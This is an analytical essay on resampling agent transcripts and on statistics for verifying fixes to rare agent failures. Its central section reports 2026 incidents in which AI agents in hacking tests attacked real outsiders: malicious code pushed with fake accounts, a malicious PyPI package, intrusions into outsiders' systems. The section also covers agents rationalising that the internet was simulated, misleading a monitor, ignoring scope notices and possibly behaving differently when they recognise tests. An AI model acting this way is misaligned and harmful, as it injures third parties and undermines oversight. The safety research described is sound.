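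The grader that decides whether a continuation failed can also be wrong. Suppose a language model does the grading and overlooks one refund in ten. When the engineer redraws step 3 of the original refund agent, all 100 continuations end in a refund, but the grader detects only about 90. The last step then seems to change the outcome, so the latest-step rule wrongly selects it. Shah recommends grading with fixed rules where possible, such as checking whether the agent called the refund tool.

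Running many continuations is expensive. For a 40-step run, 100 continuations from every step means 4,000 continuations, about as much work as 2,000 complete runs. Computing Shapley values with 100 random orders and 20 continuations for each set would need about 82,000 continuations. Reading the transcripts costs far less. Barke and colleagues put the cost of AgentRx at $0.18 per transcript in its cheaper mode, and Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE read all 1,228 of their test transcripts for about $1.90.

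An engineer could therefore let a reader of the transcript suggest a step and resample only the steps around it. DeFA's choice was within three steps of the marked error in 71.7% of Who&When cases. At 100 continuations per step, testing that seven-step window would take 700 continuations, compared with 4,000 for every step of a 40-step run. But most Who&When transcripts have at most ten steps, so a seven-step window covers most of the run. On a 40-step run, DeFA's choice would probably fall within three steps of the error less often.

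Another option is to test every fifth step and then the four steps inside the interval where the failure rate rises most. That takes 12 tests, or 1,200 continuations, and no one has to read the run. It works well when one decision causes most of the rise, but it can miss a harmful choice if the agent partly recovers from it before the next tested step.

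## What repeated replay showed about the 2026 cyber-test incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies during tests of their hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic both investigated by resampling, usually after changing something in the transcript. The results show that a harmful choice can depend strongly on an agent's circumstances, but the replayed runs differed from the originals in ways that limit what we can conclude from the figures.

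### The incidents

All the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network. For its runs in July, the Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In the worst run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and it used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Nobody approved the code, and the Institute found no real harm, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

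The Institute ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the ten runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

Anthropic also disclosed four incidents from its own testing, all in exercises built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic published its analysis in September.

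| Model | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed | The session timed out |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outsider's system after its own target had shut down | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
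| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system after accidentally cutting off its own target | The agent used up its token budget |

The ending given for Opus 4.7 comes from the run Anthropic studied most closely. Fifteen outside machines installed the PyPI package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to inspect them.

Three of the four agents had run out of ways to solve the exercise as intended. The research model's target machine had switched off after 24 hours, the Opus 4.6 version had made its own target unreachable, and Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on the right target without finding the flag.

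Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Those transcripts cover many other kinds of work, so dividing seven bad runs by the total would give a poor estimate of the risk in an exercise like these. The Institute's tests come closer to giving a failure rate.

### What nine runs out of 43 can show

Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%. The Wilson 95% interval is about 11% to 35%, but it assumes that every run was an independent draw under the same conditions, which wasn't true of these runs.

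The Institute used two simulated networks. Some exercises had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received such instructions. These ten runs are a different set from the ten with actions against outsiders. An agent with an impossible task may well be more likely to look beyond the exercise, so the 43 runs probably had at least two different failure rates.

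Runs with real internet access can also influence each other, because whatever one agent leaves online may still be there for the next. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Similar leftovers in the Institute's tests could have made a run more likely to fail after another had failed. Linked runs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 43 runs carried only as much information as half that many independent runs, the interval would widen to about 9% to 42%.

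Counting failures also doesn't explain them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, the Institute still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Investigators could change the evidence in a transcript and resample to see whether the model acted differently.

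### A good outcome that rarely repeated

The research model's run looks like the most reassuring of the four. The model had concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, so it attacked its network neighbours. Then it noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic restored the run to that moment and let the model continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the continuations. Anthropic also tried changing the evidence or writing the start of the model's reasoning.

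| Change to the transcript | Share of continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The model's safeguard worked about one time in 18 at that step, but an investigator who had read only the original transcript might have thought it was dependable.

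The neutral sentence is a useful control for the two assertions. The rate was 14% with it and 5.5% without it. Unless that difference is chance, adding any words to the model's reasoning changes what it does, so the effect of the assertions is better measured against 14% than against 5.5%.

Anthropic says only that the original outcome "may have been" lucky, because ten actions is a short time. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. The original stop would then have been early but not surprising. Alternatively, a model that doesn't stop at once may have settled on its plan and may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth, and only much longer continuations could show which is.

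Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. This worked far better than evidence about the company. In every continuation from the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it quit within four turns. In continuations from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

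This suggests that the lack of a way out was a background condition for the attack. The Opus 4.6 incident supports that reading. The agent tried to abandon its task eight times, but another configuration error kept the command from working, and the agent then broke into an outsider's system.

### Whether it mattered that the target was real

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described its target as a real website with real users, and it never claimed that the target was simulated. It assumed that the site belonged to the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. Anthropic resampled this run with three different additions to the transcript.

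| Addition | Any action against the real company | Reading only | Changing data, getting round a login or scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 48% | 21% |
| Registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 21% | 2% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no clear difference, presumably because the model already treated the company as real. When Anthropic asked the model whether this was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. The banner and the note contradicted the model's answer about authorisation, and its behaviour changed.

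Anthropic's percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per condition. If that was the sample size, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 55% to 80% with nothing added and 13% to 37% with the banner, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. There were no failures with the operator's note, but zero in 48 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

The probability of necessity shows how much the missing banner mattered at this step. With no banner the model acted against the company in 68.7% of continuations, and with one in 22.9%, so

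(0.687 − 0.229) / 0.687 ≈ 67%.

Assuming the banner never causes actions that would not otherwise have happened, about two thirds of the actions happened only because it was absent. For the more serious actions in the last column, the figure is 90%. The company was not at fault for this, since it had no reason to expect a confused AI agent.

Mythos 5 responded differently in the PyPI run. Its reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of them that way.

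Anthropic resampled five turns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan to upload the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, whatever evidence it saw.

When Anthropic inserted a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, though, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

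The timing of the reminder also mattered. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three.

These percentages are all multiples of five, so each group may have been as small as 20 continuations. With groups that small, the drop from 55% to 40% could easily be chance, but the gap between 90% and 40% is unlikely to be. Anthropic calls the pattern a "momentum effect" and also found it in the Opus 4.7 and research-model runs.

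An engineer might worry that an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run could have little effect by the end. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the model got the reminder when it was already close to doing harm. An early instruction might keep the attack from starting. Anthropic's four exercises had no such instruction, since the prompts never stated which systems were in scope.

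### The Institute's replays of one attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used compaction to study the July attack on the software maintainer. Compaction occurs when a transcript grows too long for the model to read. The agent replaces the transcript with a summary of its work so far and continues from there. The Institute's researchers had Mythos 5 produce such a summary just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

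The edits were up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. For each of ten models, the team made 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 per model. Across all ten models, 42% of continuations counted as attacks, meaning that the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

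Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 continuations even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section saying that the maintainer was real and out of scope, under a heading that ended "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 continuations, or 12%. With so few continuations, the true rate could be from 4% to 30%.

The team also asked the models directly about the situation at the same point. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before. Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said doing so would cause harm, and only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

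This matches what Anthropic found in the PyPI run. When asked why they did something, or whether they would do it again, these models gave answers that were a poor guide to what they did. This matters for engineers who might otherwise question an agent instead of resampling, which takes much more work.

This result is harder to reconcile with the banner deterring Opus 4.7. One of the 16 clarifications stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target in the exercise, and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. The models may differ in how much permission affects their behaviour. The position of the information could also explain the difference, since the clarification was in the middle of a long summary and the banner was in a new tool result. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put scope instructions in the system or user prompt. Nobody has published an experiment that varies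 the model and the position separately on the same transcript.

Anthropic's October assessment covers all nine of Mythos 5's bad runs at the Institute. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considers the worst of them about as serious as the PyPI incident, although the model had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum also reports, in its account of the two October analyses, that recognising harm early made attacks rarer, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This is consistent with the fading effect of the scope reminder.

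### New runs in simulated exercises

Resampling a single attack shows what a model does once it has nearly completed the attack. To learn how often models get that far, both organisations built new simulated exercises. The Institute wrote 100 scenarios and ran each two to five times per model, starting each run from a summary of failed attempts. Anthropic reports on 150 runs of exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope.

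| Model | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful act | Institute: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate in both columns, but for the two newest models, the rates in the two columns differ by a factor of 30 or more. This is partly because Anthropic counts acts such as faking an identity, while the Institute counts only the final stage of an attack. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither column estimates how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

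A low rate can also reflect the difficulty of an attack rather than a model's restraint. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero on the Institute's measure. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the runs where they didn't attack. GPT-5.5's rate would therefore be likely to rise if the attack became easier, but there is less reason to expect that of Opus 5.5.

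### How far the replays match the original runs

The resampled runs began with transcripts in which a model was already behaving badly, and Anthropic cautions that some of the misconduct in the continuations may just be the model carrying on in the same manner. Anthropic also tested other models on the same transcripts, and the results depended heavily on the starting point. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, but almost always proceeded from the point where the research model had begun to engage its neighbours. A rate from either transcript alone would have given a badly wrong impression of Opus 5.

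The Institute's starting point also differed slightly from the original. Mythos 5 had written itself a summary that called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral language in all their experiments, including those with no clarifications. This was sensible for testing how the model handles accurate information, but it means that none of the published rates applies to the exact original starting point.

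The 225 continuations per model show fairly precisely what happens after one moment in one run, but they provide no information about other moments. That is why the 100 separate scenarios are valuable, even though each was run only a few times.

The replays also differed from the original run because their tools were simulated. To keep the models from attacking the maintainer again, investigators had another model write the tool results, using details from the original run where it could. The agent might have behaved differently if these results seemed artificial, and this risk grows with the length of the continuation.

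Models also did most of the grading. The Institute used Opus 5 to classify every continuation, and Anthropic says it couldn't check all its graders' verdicts by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions alike. This reasoning fails if the change being tested also affects the grader. For example, a grader that reads "this target is real" in an edited transcript may judge the same command more harshly.

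One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run. Anthropic found that the agent's reasoning had misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A grader that reads an agent's reasoning could make the same mistake.

### Looking for a cause in training

In the experiments, giving models a way to quit, a notice about permission or a recent reminder of scope reduced the failure rate at particular steps, in some cases to zero. Evidence that the target was real reduced it much less, unless that evidence was unmistakable. The experiments do not explain why Mythos 5 in particular behaved so much worse than neighbouring models.

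Anthropic examined the model's training but did not find a single root cause. It mainly suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. If the rewards had taught Mythos 5 to argue away inconvenient facts, such reasoning should have become more common during training. Instead, mild forms of it fell from 3.4% of practice episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training.

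A narrower pattern looked more suspicious. In about 0.025% of its practice episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application it was using was simulated, which was true. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But these excuses also became rarer during training.

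The strongest evidence concerns a set of practice tasks that Anthropic prepared but dropped from the final version of Mythos 5. The tasks were impossible to complete properly, and the model could earn reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic dropped them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later compared the released model with another model trained from the same mid-training checkpoint, but with more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

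This comparison is the closest thing in the investigation to a controlled experiment, because the two models share most of their history. But it measures biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios and does not directly count attacks. Even the better version sometimes reasoned badly, so the missing tasks are at most a contributing factor.

Järviniemi and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. All the clearly invalid arguments they collected from the models supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, a view that would permit the attack. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

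Both organisations could make their tests safer without waiting for an explanation. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Removing internet access protects outsiders however often the agent fails, but it does not change the agent's tendency to attack.

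### Better training or recognition of the test

Later Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. The Institute says it can't confidently attribute the drop to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to notice that they were being tested.

An agent's belief that it is being tested can raise or lower its failure rate. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, so the test could overestimate the danger. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every severely harmful run involved a model that had said the situation was fake in some way. The model was right, which makes its conduct harder to judge. If an agent thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave well for that reason alone, so the test could underestimate the danger.

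The Institute found that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the July attack because they couldn't tell what its behaviour there meant. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often.

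A rough calculation shows how much test recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it fails to recognise a test, and never attacks when it does recognise one. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, which is one run in 300. If r is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.1 recognises the test, then

0.60 × (1 − r) = 0.003, so r = 99.5%.

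The share of runs in which Mythos 5.1 recognised the test, r, would still have to be about 97% or more, even allowing for the possibility that seeing only one failure was partly luck. If r were 90%, we would expect the model to have attacked in about 6% of all runs, or 18 runs instead of one.

This makes test recognition alone harder to support as an explanation, but doesn't rule it out. A model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so the rate of suspicion in its visible reasoning is only a lower limit. The same automated process produced all the scenarios, so they may share features that reveal they are tests, and the model could be recognising almost all of them. The two explanations may also overlap, because practice on impossible tasks could teach a model both to accept failure and to recognise an impossible task as a test.

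Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. Good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise is weaker evidence. To learn whether a newer model would have left the maintainer alone, investigators would need a setting that the model believes is real, but they can't use the real internet and real strangers to create it.

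## Showing that a fix worked when failures come by chance

After an engineer changes the prompt, a tool or the model to address the likely cause of a failure, one clean run proves little, because the agent probably passed most of the time before the change too. The engineer has to compare failure rates with and without the change, which takes more runs when the failure is rarer.

### How many clean runs are enough

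If an agent fails on a share p of runs, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineer needs enough runs to bring this down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 59 runs for a failure rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for one in a thousand.

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs in a row, which is the rate at which that many clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could still be 0.3%.

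In the rule, n is the number of independent runs. Suppose an engineer runs ten tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. If the agent always fails on some tasks and never on others, repeating a task adds no information, so n is only ten. Up to 26% of similar tasks could still fail every time.

### Comparing the old rate with the new

A repair often makes a failure rarer without removing it. To tell a fall from p₁ to p₂ from chance, an engineer needs roughly this many runs before the repair, and the same number after it:

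n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420 runs before the fix and 420 after.

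| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 10% | 1% | 97 |
| 4% | 1% | 421 |
| 10% | 5% | 431 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,665 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Engineers can easily set targets that take too many runs to check. *From a Bug to a Behavior Rate*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, sensibly describes an agent's failure as "a rate, not a switch". It recommends goals such as cutting malformed tool calls from 0.4% to under 0.1%, and calls such goals more testable than a promise to fix the bug. Testing for that reduction would take about 4,300 runs before the fix and another 4,300 after it.

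### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

A fixed number of runs can be wasteful. If a repaired agent fails five of its first 20 runs, the other 400 are unnecessary. But an engineer who repeats an ordinary significance test after every batch, and stops at the first positive result, is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. With ten evenly spaced tests, the probability of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises from the nominal 5% to about 19%.

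Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After each run, it updates a measure of how much more likely the results so far are under one failure rate than under another.

Suppose an engineer knows the old agent fails on 4% of runs and hopes the repaired one fails on 1%. The score starts at 1. A clean run is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. The engineer accepts the repair if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 0.2.

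With these limits, 98 clean runs in a row are enough to accept the repair. Each failure adds about 45 clean runs to the total, and a second failure within the first 39 runs ends the test. The engineer has at most a 5% chance of accepting a repair that did nothing, and at most a 20% chance of rejecting one that reached 1%. On average the test takes about 150 runs if the repair worked and 80 if it did nothing. A test of similar strength with a fixed number of runs takes about 200. (All these figures treat the old rate as known, which is why they are so far below 420 on each side.)

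Frequent looks do no harm because, at the old failure rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.96 × 1.03125 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 1

The score therefore tends to grow only if the failure rate has fallen. Statisticians call such a score an e-value. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to let testers choose their next test case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like.

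Another approach is to stop running trials when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks such a rule by completing about 2,000 trials in each condition, noting where the rule would have stopped, and comparing the score at that point with the score from all the trials. Its precision threshold of 0.05 may be fine for benchmark scores, but it is too coarse to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 1% rate.

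### What regression testing for agents saves

Developers normally rerun a set of regression tests after every change to check whether anything that used to work has gotten worse. This gets expensive with agents. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) considers running 50 scenarios 100 times each at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

AgentAssay adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. It also uses Wald's test, which needed 22 trials instead of 100 in Bhardwaj's experiments. However, the agents passed every trial in this comparison, so there was no fall in the pass rate for the test to detect. An agent that passes all 22 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 13%. The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hundreds of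 steps.

Bhardwaj also compares how the agents behave, such as how many tokens they use and how their steps are structured. This comparison detected 86% of behavioural changes while the pass rate stayed at 100%. Such changes could give early warning of a problem, but they may be harmless. The reported saving of 100% comes from analysing old transcripts instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version still requires live runs.

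*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent in real use that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper uses 574 past runs of the test to look for ways to estimate the full score from fewer questions. The best method chose each question based on the earlier answers, and with 200 questions it missed the full score by an average of 1.03 percentage points. She and Lin adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions spread across the range of difficulty, which missed by about 1.4 points.

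A saving of over 60% for an error of one point is good if the engineer only wants the overall score. But one point is about five questions, so a repair could break several of them without visibly changing the score. She and Lin measured errors in scores and rankings, not how often the shorter test missed a regression. They also tried reusing old results for questions that almost always passed or almost always failed. This was less accurate, and it would be a poor check on a repair because the engineer would not rerun the tasks that had worked until then.

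Tests based on recordings take very little time and computation. Chawla and Koul ran their whole set of six recorded incidents in 3.6 milliseconds with no calls to a real model, so developers could run it after every code change. But recordings can't show how often an agent will attempt a harmful action. To test that, Huo and colleagues want standard testing software to support statements about many repeated runs, such as "at most 1% of runs delete a live file".

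### Runs that resemble real use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions tested. In the September deletion, Claude Code's script followed Windows junctions out of an old copy and into the live project. Ten thousand clean runs on folders without junctions would not show that a fix had worked.

In an invented example, 2% of users' folders contain junctions, and the agent deletes live files on 10% of runs in those folders and on none elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.2%, so an engineer who tests a realistic mix of folders needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. With junctions in every test folder, 29 runs are enough. The engineer can then multiply the measured rate by 2% to estimate how often users will meet the failure. This works only if the engineer knows that junctions matter and how common they are.

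The conditions of real use also change after the test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users, stored documents, models and tools, and recommends watching for them with change-point detection, which compares incoming results with an earlier baseline and raises an alarm when they differ too much. A more sensitive alarm catches a real change sooner but also goes off more often by chance.

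The agent may change before a long test is finished. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five coding-agent harnesses, the software around the model that manages its instructions, tools and memory. Each harness averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

### When a repair moves the failure

A prompt that forbids deletion might stop an agent from destroying live files but also make it leave old files where they cause errors. If the engineer tests only for the original failure, the fix will look completely successful.

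Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this kind of trade-off when developers replace one model with another. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the test's questions got reliably worse and 11.3% got reliably better. All nine of their comparisons contained changes in both directions.

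These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the labels showing which model had given each answer, their procedure found almost no reliable changes. But the percentages are probably higher than they would be on typical questions, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave mixed results. They also tested single answers rather than agent runs, and replacing a whole model is a bigger change than adding a sentence to a prompt.

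An engineer who tests 100 unaffected tasks for side effects at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms. Xu and Wu therefore limited the expected share of false alarms among the questions they flagged. Comparing a single run before a change with a single run after it is much less accurate. They cite an earlier study of small open models in which this method missed 42% of the reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

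One compromise is to test groups of related tasks. *CASPER* (2026) chooses groups in which the model should perform about equally well, such as all tasks that involve clearing out old folders. Testing a group gives the engineer more runs to count than testing a single task, and it can reveal worse performance on one kind of task that an overall average would hide.

### Failures too rare to test for

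Some failures would be unacceptable even once in a million runs. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, an engineer would need three million clean runs. At $5 a run, they would cost $15 million, and any significant change to the agent restarts the count.

Engineers ran into this limit with aircraft software, where a common target for the worst failures is fewer than one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a program meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

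Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny only if the versions failed independently. Programmers tend to make related mistakes, and showing that the versions are independent enough would again take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to having a second model check an agent's commands. If the agent and the checker each miss a danger once in a thousand cases, both will miss it once in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated.

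Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean runs, there is only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. To be confident about many more runs than that, the engineer would need strong evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about the code. For an agent, withdrawing write access is usually easier than producing such a proof.

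### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether the behaviour occurred in a single trial. Two prompts may both look safe in such a test even though one has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance.

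The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger sample will contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability p among n prompts rises with n, and that −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger samples.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000. The forecast failure probability for the riskiest prompt is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

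The main experiments measured how likely Claude models were to give specific instructions for making dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the share of forecasts that close fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

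The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use. The researchers didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Because each forecast depends on ten prompts, an unusual sample can distort it. The researchers studied single answers and multiple-choice questions, not agents that use tools. An engineer might be able to restore many transcripts to a dangerous step and measure the probability of a harmful command at each, but nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for those probabilities.

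### Dismissing a real defect as chance

Engineers who know that agents vary can also give up too early. The tianpan.co post argues that if a reported answer never reappears on replay, the engineer has "correctly measured" that it was a low-probability output. But the original request may instead have hit a fault that the replays didn't trigger.

Anthropic had such faults in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes what users saw.

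| Bug | What it did | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, with a peak of 16% of requests in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Caused errors while the model was choosing tokens, leading to odd characters or broken code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
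| Compiler bug | Disrupted a step that narrows the choice to the likeliest tokens, so poorer outputs came up too often | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, adds that the routing error began on 5 August, that it affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and that its impact grew from 29 August until a repair on 4 September. None of these accounts gives the share of requests affected by the other two bugs.

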